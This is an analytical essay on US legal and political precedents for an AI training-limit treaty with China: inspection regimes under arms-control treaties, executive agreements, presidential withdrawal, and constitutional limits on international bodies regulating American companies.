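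When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) selects an American plant for a routine inspection, it notifies the State Department, which must authorise the visit and should tell the owner within six hours. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a company need not fear that the visit will lead to a pollution case. The inspectors can examine equipment, processes and records that bear on compliance. They can't see financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it.

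The owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get an administrative warrant, which a judge has to issue promptly if the paperwork shows that the inspection follows the treaty's rules. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, a much higher standard. Once a judge has approved the inspection, blocking it can cost the company up to $25,000 a day. (A criminal case under another part of the statute reached the Supreme Court as *Bond v. United States*, which matters for the constitutional limits on treaties.)

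A company that loses a trade secret can sue the US government. If it makes an initial showing that an inspector took or leaked the information, the government has to prove otherwise. The government can then seek the money from the inspector's home country, and a country that helped with the theft faces at least five years of sanctions. An inspector who wilfully leaks confidential information can go to prison for up to five years. The president may object to any individual inspector, and no court can review that decision.

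#### Did the exceptions weaken the treaty?

The consent and warrant rules probably did little to hinder routine inspections, because a judge has almost no discretion to refuse a warrant once the paperwork is in order. The limits on how often inspectors can visit largely match those in the convention.

Two other provisions are harder to defend. One forbids sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. Laboratories in the United States can analyse the samples to OPCW standards, but other members then have to trust an American result about an American plant. The other lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility" if the inspection may threaten national security. This conflicts with the convention's rule on challenge inspections, and any government with something to hide could adopt the same provision.

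The refusal power has mattered less than one might expect. No member requested a challenge inspection of any country in the convention's first 25 years. The United States had no secret programme to protect, so its exceptions mostly weakened its position when it asked other countries to be open. The sample ban and the warrant rules came from the Senate's conditions, and Helms might never have allowed a vote without them.

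An AI treaty could tolerate some of these exceptions much better than others. A ban on removing samples translates fairly easily into a rule that code and model weights stay in the building and inspectors run their checks on machines there. A general right to refuse inspections would make the treaty unworkable, because China would want the same right, and either government could plausibly call every frontier data centre a matter of national security.

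Under the chemical treaty, a plant can keep operating if the president refuses to admit inspectors. But the institute's draft requires inspectors to approve a training run in advance, so keeping them out of a data centre would also stop the run. The exception could protect an American project only by letting the run go ahead without approval, which would amount to an exemption from the treaty.

### Nuclear inspectors and the national security exclusion

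The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to make them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and short-notice access to more places. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (2004) distinguishes the model text for countries without nuclear weapons from the version that the United States signed in June 1998.

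The American version contains a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep the agency away from any activity of direct national security significance and from places and information connected with it. The American government alone decides what qualifies. Because the country is allowed to have nuclear weapons, the inspections aren't meant to find out whether it has any. In the U.S. Code, Congress describes American participation as "completely voluntary" and meant to put American civilian sites under the same inspections as other countries'. Inspecting American sites also answers a complaint from countries such as Germany and Japan, whose nuclear companies didn't want a burden that their American competitors didn't share.

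President George W. Bush publicly asked the Senate to approve the protocol in February 2004 (Lugar, *US Senate ratifies the Additional Protocol*, 2004). The committee, now chaired by Richard Lugar, reported it favourably on 26 March with two conditions and eight understandings (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). The Senate consented five days later. One condition required the president to certify that rules for using the national security exclusion and managed access would be in force within 180 days of ratification, so the Senate wanted proof that the exception would work before inspectors arrived.

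Even with so little opposition, the remaining steps took almost five years. Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006 as the second half of the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, which was mainly about nuclear trade with India. The implementing law borrowed heavily from the chemical weapons law. According to Class Weekly's summary, the agency needs the US government's authorisation for each visit, a private owner can insist on an administrative warrant, and environmental and workplace safety officials do not attend. The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, two weeks before Bush left office, as Nuclear Engineering International's *US Additional Protocol enters into force* (2009) reports.

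Nuclear companies put up little resistance because they were used to federal inspectors and already needed a licence for almost everything they did. The protocol is weak evidence that the United States would accept limits on itself, since it excluded the American weapons programme. An AI treaty with a similar exclusion would let each government continue the projects that most worried the other.

### The biological weapons protocol

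The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would require members to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. By the summer of 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Toth, had produced a 218-page compromise, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments spoke in its favour. Then, on 25 July, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it and that no changes could fix it.

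He gave his reasons in a speech, which the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reproduces. The main one was that the chemical treaty's method does not work for biology. Making the ingredients of chemical weapons takes a limited number of specialised plants with recognisable equipment. A government can list them all, and an unlisted one looks suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could make a weapon. Mahley estimated that the United States alone has thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites. Inspectors would see a small sample of such sites, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

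Mahley also thought the visits would expose secrets. In a drug factory, even the capacity of the equipment can reveal how large a market the company expects. A firm that shielded everything sensitive might look guilty, and competitors could exploit that. He worried too about American biodefence work, and about governments that wanted to end export controls in return for their agreement. The text did not meet requirements that his delegation had called essential to getting the Senate's consent, so he could not predict that the United States would join even if the protocol had merit.

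#### The drug companies

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was much warier of this protocol, because inspectors would now visit its members' own laboratories and factories. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper co-written by a PhRMA vice-president, cites a 1999 measure in Congress that warned of companies losing such investments and called for trial visits during the negotiations. A review written for the Arms Control Association found that the American drug industry considered the verification rules in the chairman's text too intrusive, while most outside experts wanted them stronger.

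The industry had already influenced the draft. American negotiators had insisted on narrower declarations than the main European governments wanted, citing drug companies' secrets and biodefence research, according to another Arms Control Association article. The United States then rejected the draft partly because the declarations were incomplete.

#### The critics' replies

Pearson and colleagues went through Mahley's speech almost line by line. They pointed out that opponents of the chemical treaty had also predicted damage to innocent companies, and had been wrong. The protocol would have required declarations only from the most relevant sites, perhaps 2,500 worldwide. Inspectors would have visited about 3.6 percent of these a year, chosen at random, so an average site would have been visited about once in 28 years. Pearson and colleagues also argued that the visits were meant to build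 confidence between governments over time, and that the protocol should be compared with the existing convention, which had no inspections.

James Leonard, a former American ambassador who testified on the same panel as Mahley two weeks before the speech, made a similar case. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) records his view that the protocol was imperfect but would still improve American security.

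The critics make the stronger case about secrets, at least for routine visits, although they were writing barely a year after inspections of American chemical companies began. Their case on detection is weaker. When they say that visits build confidence, they come close to conceding that a determined government could hide a weapons programme from inspectors. It is less clear that this justified walking out, since the United States offered nothing comparable in its place and the convention still has no inspectors.

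### What carries over to AI companies

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Additional Protocol | Biological weapons protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| American decision | Senate consent, April 1997 | Senate consent, March 2004 | Rejected by the president, July 2001 |
| Industry | Strong support | Little resistance | Drug companies found it too intrusive |
| Confidential information | Warrants, damages, prison for leaks | Warrants, managed access | Safeguards that Washington thought too weak |
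| Security exception | President can refuse an inspection | US can exclude sensitive activities | Partial protection for biodefence |
| Could the body stop a lawful company project? | No | No | No |

In all three cases the outcome matched what the affected industry wanted, though that doesn't prove industry decided it. Bush's administration had its own objections to the biological protocol, and a different president might have kept negotiating. But general hostility to international inspectors can't explain the refusal, because Bush asked the Senate to approve the nuclear protocol three years later. The best clue is probably that PhRMA, which had supported inspections when they mainly concerned other companies' chemicals, resisted them when they reached its members' most valuable secrets.

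The largest data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors could keep a reasonably complete list of them. But the institute's limit of sixteen H100 chips is low enough that universities and ordinary businesses can afford clusters above it. The number of sites to list would then be much closer to Mahley's tens of thousands of laboratories, unless the owners moved their clusters into declared facilities, as the draft requires.

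AI companies are at least as vulnerable as the drug companies to losing secrets. A thief can copy a model's weights or a training method, and the company may never find out. How much an inspector needs to see depends on the treaty. Counting chips and measuring electricity would reveal fairly little. Inspectors who approved training runs under the institute's draft would see code and training data, whereas Congress generally kept chemical inspectors away from research data.

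The chemical companies also had an easier choice than AI companies would. They did not sell nerve gas, so the treaty banned nothing they wanted to make, and they would have lost trade if the United States had stayed out. A halt to frontier training would ban the AI companies' next product. Trial inspections, damages for stolen secrets and prison terms for leaks could make these companies more willing to accept foreign inspectors, but could not make up for the loss of that product.

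The Senate has twice accepted international inspections of private companies, once by a wide margin over the committee chairman's objections. Under both treaties, American officials still decide what companies may do. A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the IAEA inspects afterwards. An AI treaty could follow the same pattern, with an American agency approving each training run under agreed limits and international inspectors checking the agency's work. Giving the inspectors the power to block a training run would go beyond both precedents.

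## What a president can join, and leave, without the Senate

The treaties that brought international inspectors into American companies went through the Senate, but presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. According to a count cited in a 2001 Congressional Research Service study, about 6 percent of American agreements between 1946 and 1972 were treaties, 88 percent relied at least partly on a statute, and the rest relied on the president's authority alone. Oona Hathaway's *Treaties' End* counts 375 treaties and more than 2,700 executive agreements between 1980 and 2000. An AI agreement could also avoid the two-thirds vote, but the easiest ways to do so give the president the least power over American companies.

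| Route | Who approves it | Example | Binding in international law? | Could it stop an American training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | World Trade Organization, 1994 | Yes | Yes, if the statute sets the limit |
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The president, within that treaty's terms | Jurisdiction over US troops in Japan | Yes | No existing treaty covers this |
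| Sole executive agreement | The president | US-Ukraine investment fund, 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | No | No |

### Ordinary majorities in both houses

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement before or after the negotiations. Usually it first passes a statute that lets the president make agreements on a subject such as foreign aid, and it does not vote on the resulting agreements. For major trade deals, it votes on the finished agreement.

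Congress approved American membership of the WTO this way. The House passed the bill by 288 votes to 146 on 29 November 1994, and the Senate passed it by 76 to 24 two days later. Under a procedure called fast track, Congress had agreed in advance to vote quickly, without amendments or filibusters. The WTO bill had enough Senate votes to have passed as a treaty, but the North American Free Trade Agreement, which passed the Senate by 61 to 38 in 1993, did not.

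Some scholars thought the WTO agreement needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, argued that the Constitution gives one procedure for important agreements and Congress can't substitute an easier one. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove disagreed, saying that Congress and presidents had legitimately established the easier procedure in the 1940s. Most scholars now accept that procedure, at least for trade. The courts have avoided the question, and in 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have been a treaty.

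An AI treaty would need implementing legislation anyway, so Congress could approve the agreement and enact its limits in the same bill. If all 56 Democrats in the next Senate supported the bill, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, instead of the 11 needed to approve a treaty. Fast-track rules could let the bill pass without any Republican votes, but opponents could filibuster the bill that created those rules.

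Senators would probably resist losing their two-thirds vote on something that looks like arms control. When the Senate consented to New START, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. Congress has made at least one large exception. In 1972 both houses approved, by joint resolution, a five-year interim agreement that set the first Soviet-American limits on long-range missile launchers.

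Federal law forbids the president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. A cap on commercial AI training may not count as a limit on armaments, but opponents could cite the law to challenge a president who agreed to such a cap alone.

### Agreements on the president's authority

Some treaties authorise later agreements. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan about who could try American soldiers stationed there, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for it, knowing that the agreement was coming. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) finds that the State Department cites earlier treaties as authority less often than statutes or the Constitution. No existing treaty authorises limits on AI, but a future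 one could let presidents settle details such as inspection schedules without a new vote.

A sole executive agreement needs no treaty or statute to authorize it. The State Department has recently cited only the president's constitutional powers as the legal authority for a security agreement with Ukraine, a Ukrainian reconstruction fund and the agreement that set up the Board of Peace. The department usually cites a power to conduct foreign relations. The Congressional Research Service notes that Article II does not mention such a power and that courts have said little about how far it extends.

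The Supreme Court has been most willing to uphold these agreements when they settle financial claims with another government. In 1981 it let the president suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The Court relied partly on a long history of Congress accepting such settlements. Presidents have no similar history of using an agreement to close a lawful American business, so the decision may be of limited use as a precedent for imposing an AI agreement on companies.

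If Trump and Xi Jinping signed a binding cap on the size of AI training runs, it would bind the United States under international law. An American developer could still start a run above the cap, because the agreement would not by itself give any agency power to stop it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a president turn an international obligation into domestic law on his own.

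Outsiders have long found it hard to check the legal basis for executive agreements. The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway sued for the State Department's memos to Congress on more than 5,000 agreements made between 1989 and 2017. In a 2020 article, they described serious gaps in the department's reporting and publication, and found that many memos cited statutes that did not clearly authorise the agreement. Congress often had no practical way to tell whether a president had exceeded his authority.

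### Political commitments and what Congress hears about them

A president who doesn't want to bind the country in law can make a political commitment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, shows how much such a commitment can achieve. Just Security recounts that Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made weapons-grade plutonium. International inspectors checked these steps before the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions in January 2016. But Trump was able to leave the deal in May 2018 without breaking a treaty.

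For fifty years, the law on reporting agreements to Congress ignored political commitments. That law, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, covered only binding agreements, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments* called it "highly-limited and long-outdated". Congress amended it in 2022. The State Department must now do the following:

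- Send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of new agreements every month, including signed agreements that are not yet in force.
- Send them important non-binding instruments too, along with any others that the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests in writing.
- Explain the legal authority for each one.
- Publish most of the texts within 120 days of their taking effect.

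A US-China understanding on AI would probably count as important under the department's test of whether an instrument affects Americans' rights or creates a new commitment for the whole country. But the law has two large gaps. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which could include an understanding about military AI. It also clearly requires officials to write down oral agreements only if they are binding. Two presidents could therefore reach an informal oral understanding without producing a text for Congress to review.

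The department has also been slow to comply. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that the department report more promptly and completely. Lawfare's publisher is suing over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The judge accepted that a publisher is injured when the government withholds information a statute requires it to release. This reasoning could help outsiders obtain the text of an AI agreement, but it would not help them overturn the agreement.

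### How Congress can reclaim a vote

Besides requiring reports, Congress can delay what a president has promised. In 2015 it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1, because members of both parties wanted a say on Obama's nuclear deal. The law covers any agreement about Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is legally binding.

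Under the act, the president has five days to send Congress the agreement, any side deals, a report on verification and a certification that the agreement serves American security. He then can't lift statutory sanctions for 30 days. Congress can stop him from lifting them under the agreement by passing a resolution of disapproval in that time, but he can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override him. A president with slightly more than a third of one house on his side can therefore carry out the deal, whereas a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate.

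In September 2015, opponents of the Iran nuclear deal got 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed to end debate on a resolution disapproving it. The resolution never came to a final vote, so Obama didn't need to veto it. The sanctions relief went ahead although a majority of the Senate opposed it.

Trump tested the law again on 17 June 2026, when he and Iran's president signed a three-page memorandum to end that year's war. Iran promised not to develop nuclear weapons and to keep its nuclear programme unchanged while talks continued. Senators of both parties had already demanded a review, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Trump seemed to agree. *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (Misztal, 2026) quotes him saying "Send it to Congress, please".

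The administration sent the memorandum the day after the signing. Four days later the Treasury suspended sanctions on Iranian oil, without waiting the 30 days. In *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), former State Department lawyers Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie argue that this appears to break the act. They found no sign of the verification report, the certification or the side deals that Vice President J. D. Vance had mentioned. The administration seems to have relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion that some or all of the act did not apply.

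The act's scope is open to some argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), written before the memorandum's text was public, noted that a mere promise to negotiate later might fall outside the act. The memorandum went further, since Iran also agreed to freeze its programme. Kittrie's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (International Law and Security Forum) concludes that the act clearly covers it. Kittrie also thinks the memorandum promised more than a president can deliver, because it commits the United States to lift some sanctions that only Congress can end.

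Congress could write a similar law for AI agreements, covering any understanding with China, in whatever form, about limits on training. The law could bar officials for 30 days from using federal powers to impose those limits on American companies. But a president could again decide that the law doesn't apply, and to respond, Congress would need enough votes or someone with the right to sue. A company that had lost access to its own data centre would be in a much better position to sue than members of Congress usually are.

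### Imposing a deal on AI developers under existing law

A president who made an AI deal alone would need an existing statute to enforce it. The Trump administration has already used or threatened two such statutes against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

#### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Officials feared that a way around the models' safeguards would give attackers dangerous hacking abilities, but Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow.

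The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls at the end of the month after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

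The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

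Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model with ordinary software. Fable's users get answers to their prompts but never see the weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the source code. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that it is hard to see why access to a model's answers should count as an export when access to the compiled program does not. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the authority plausible, especially for the weights, but argues that Congress should set standards for using it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued.

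Even if the government won that case, export controls would not let it require approval before a model is trained. Suppose an agreement with China banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Commerce Department might refuse to let a company sell a model above that limit abroad, which would cost the company a great deal of money. It might also bar foreign researchers from accessing the weights, which would disrupt most leading developers. But if American employees trained the model in Texas for American customers, the controls would not apply because the company would have exported nothing.

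#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines what the act would allow.

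The government often uses the act to move its orders to the front of a company's queue. It can also make companies accept contracts, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as it thinks necessary. It used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium, but has barely used it since. A president might argue that this power also lets him allocate AI chips away from large training runs. He would have to persuade a court that stopping production promotes national defence, and that Congress meant a law written for steel mills and tank factories to cover this.

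The Defense Production Act's reporting powers fit an AI agreement better. Biden used them in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump later revoked the order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require governments to collect some of the same information. A president could probably demand it again without a new law, as long as this part of the act remains in force.

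Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed a five-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Eight days after that deadline, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That money came from a separate part of the act, so the announcement is little evidence of whether the powers to allocate chips or demand reports were still in force.

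#### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 looks broader. A president who has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat can block or prohibit many transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Trump used the act to impose tariffs on most of the world.

The Supreme Court rejected those tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise an executive action of great economic or political importance, and they saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide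 the case.

The ruling left in place the president's power under the act to prohibit transactions. A president could probably use it to stop an American company from renting chips to a Chinese laboratory. Using it against a purely American training run would be much harder, because the president would have to show both a threat that comes largely from abroad and a foreign interest in the property. Foreign shareholders or leased foreign equipment might sometimes supply that interest, but a president who relied on such an interest to halt a whole domestic industry would be making the kind of claim that worried Roberts. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", so it might protect some of what a model produces.

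A president can't fill these gaps by declaring the situation urgent. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

The president could still put a lot of informal pressure on companies. When the Commerce Department eased its order against Anthropic in June, OpenAI was also limiting the release of a new model at the government's request. An executive order that month created a voluntary system in which developers can give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, questioned whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. A White House accord in September 2026 also relies on voluntary commitments. Companies that need government contracts and permits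 might well comply with an AI agreement that no statute enforces, but China would have little reason to consider their voluntary compliance guaranteed.

### The AI agreements so far

Presidents have already reached several international understandings about AI, and none limits what a company may train. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made a legal commitment or agreed to inspections. American policy already required human control, so Biden gave up very little, but the two leaders had never made such a statement together before.

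The United States has also joined a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. The State Department has reported it to Congress as a non-binding instrument made on the president's authority alone.

The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and the United States helped negotiate the convention as an observer. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention requires its parties to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities but, as American negotiators had wanted, lets each government choose how to address risks from private companies. It also exempts national security activities.

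Biden left office without sending the AI convention to the Senate, and the United States has not ratified it. Trump's January 2026 order to leave dozens of organisations included the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, but not the AI convention. The US signature therefore remains in place, but it has no effect on American developers.

Talks with China went further in 2026. Before a September dialogue on AI, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to set up an emergency channel and begin discussing how to slow the most advanced AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American delegation, had already dismissed a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". Axios reported that after Trump and Xi met that month, the United States announced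 a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

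The amended reporting law handles this kind of promise badly. If the leaders only spoke about guardrails and did not mean to bind their countries, the State Department may have no duty to write the promise down. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, who will be a Democrat from January 2027, could still make a written request for any text. An incident channel can be useful without a detailed legal text, since each side can find out whether the other answers. A promise about training runs would need agreed numbers and some way to check them.

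### How presidents leave

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one, and presidents have claimed the power to end treaties. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

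The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that judges shouldn't answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a whole had not voted to oppose Carter. The treaty ended, and later presidents have treated withdrawal as their own decision.

Trump used that freedom with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987 to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles, with inspections on both sides, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. In February 2019 Trump gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended that August without a vote in Congress. He had a serious reason to leave, because the treaty could not protect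 the United States if Russia was breaking it, but the Senate's earlier approval had no legal effect on his decision.

#### In and out of the Paris Agreement

Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in September 2016 without asking Congress. He could make a fairly good case for doing so. The Senate had approved the UN climate convention, which Paris builds on, in 1992, existing law already let him regulate some emissions, and countries had no legal duty to meet their own targets. Just before the final session in December 2015, American officials found a "shall" in the text that would have made rich countries' targets sound compulsory, and the organisers changed it to "should". A binding target would have made it much harder for Obama to avoid the Senate.

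Under the Paris Agreement, a country could not give notice to leave until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. Trump gave notice on the first possible day, and the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country had rejoined by 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Terms.Law's *International Withdrawal*, so the United States had joined and left twice in less than ten years.

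For climate policy, each change was damaging but reversible. An AI agreement would be much harder to repair. If the United States could cap its training runs in 2029 and lift the cap in 2033, China would have to guess years in advance whether the next president would stay in the agreement. It might keep a secret programme as insurance, which would give American intelligence agencies a reason to recommend leaving.

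#### The order to leave 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected to the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists obscure bodies such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but also the UN climate convention. The administration complained that many of them promote "global governance" (quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) also gives sovereignty as a reason.

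The order relies on the president's general authority under the Constitution and the law, and mentions no role for the Senate in leaving a convention that senators had approved. What counts as leaving is less clear, because for UN bodies the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law", which falls short of formally leaving a treaty. Under the climate convention, formal withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives notice.

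It is also unsettled whether a future president could rejoin a treaty without a second Senate vote. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, has argued that a president can, because the Senate's original consent still counts. If she is wrong, rejoining would take the votes of 67 senators, even though one president can withdraw within a year. Returning to the Paris Agreement would also be harder, because only parties to the climate convention can join it.

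#### The law to protect NATO membership

Congress has tried to prevent one withdrawal. A December 2023 law bars the president from withdrawing the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars him from spending money on a withdrawal. Its sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a senator.

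No president has tested the law. The law would at least remove Powell's objection in *Goldwater*, since Congress has now taken a clear position. But the executive branch has already rejected a much weaker restriction. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving formal notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. In May 2020 Trump's administration gave formal notice without waiting 120 days, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power over treaties. A court might disagree, but it could rule only if someone had the right to sue.

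### Why the Senate's vote isn't enough

The Senate's approval may still be a useful sign that an agreement will last. In a 2019 article, the law professor Julian Nyarko found that American treaties tend to survive longer than executive agreements. Perhaps the difficult vote persuades other governments that the United States is serious. But presidents may also choose treaties for agreements they already expect to last, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

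Hathaway thinks an agreement approved by both houses should be harder to abandon than a treaty, because it is tied to a statute that the president can't repeal. US membership of the WTO is some evidence for this view. Trump has repeatedly attacked the organisation, and his first administration disabled its appeals system, but the United States is still a member. Congress kept a right to vote on leaving every five years, and the House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. But American exporters had much to lose from leaving, which may matter more than the form of the agreement.

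A statute also depends on a president willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for most of that year while he looked for a buyer. A president who disliked an AI agreement could also refuse to enforce its limits, and an American company might then start a banned training run while the United States was still formally a member.

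If a president withdrew from the agreement but Congress left the statute alone, American companies would remain under the limits after China was free of them. Most senators, including many who had voted for the treaty, would not defend that arrangement for long. The statute could delay an American return to frontier training by a few months, but it would probably not prevent it unless enough members of Congress still thought the training itself was too dangerous.

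## Constitutional limits on giving an international body power over American companies

A treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate can still be challenged successfully in court. Suppose the United States has joined a treaty that requires companies to get an international agency's permission before starting certain AI training runs. The agency refuses a Texas company that already has the chips, data and electricity contract it needs, and no American official reviews the decision. The company then asks a federal judge to declare that it may start anyway.

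A company challenging the agency's refusal would probably sue the American officials who enforce it, because the agency itself is hard to sue. Treaties often give international bodies immunity from lawsuits. Where they don't, American law can give these bodies the same immunity as foreign governments, which generally covers regulation but not ordinary commercial dealings.

### Does the refusal bind the company without a statute?

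Some treaties are self-executing, which means they become federal law as soon as the United States ratifies them. Others bind the country internationally but have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a statute. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the police had never told him he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed him and 50 other Mexicans a new review of their cases.

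The Supreme Court held that this ruling did not bind the Texas courts, although nobody disputed that it bound the United States under international law. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which Chief Justice John Roberts read as a promise that the political branches would act later. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and that veto would be pointless if American judges had to enforce the rulings automatically.

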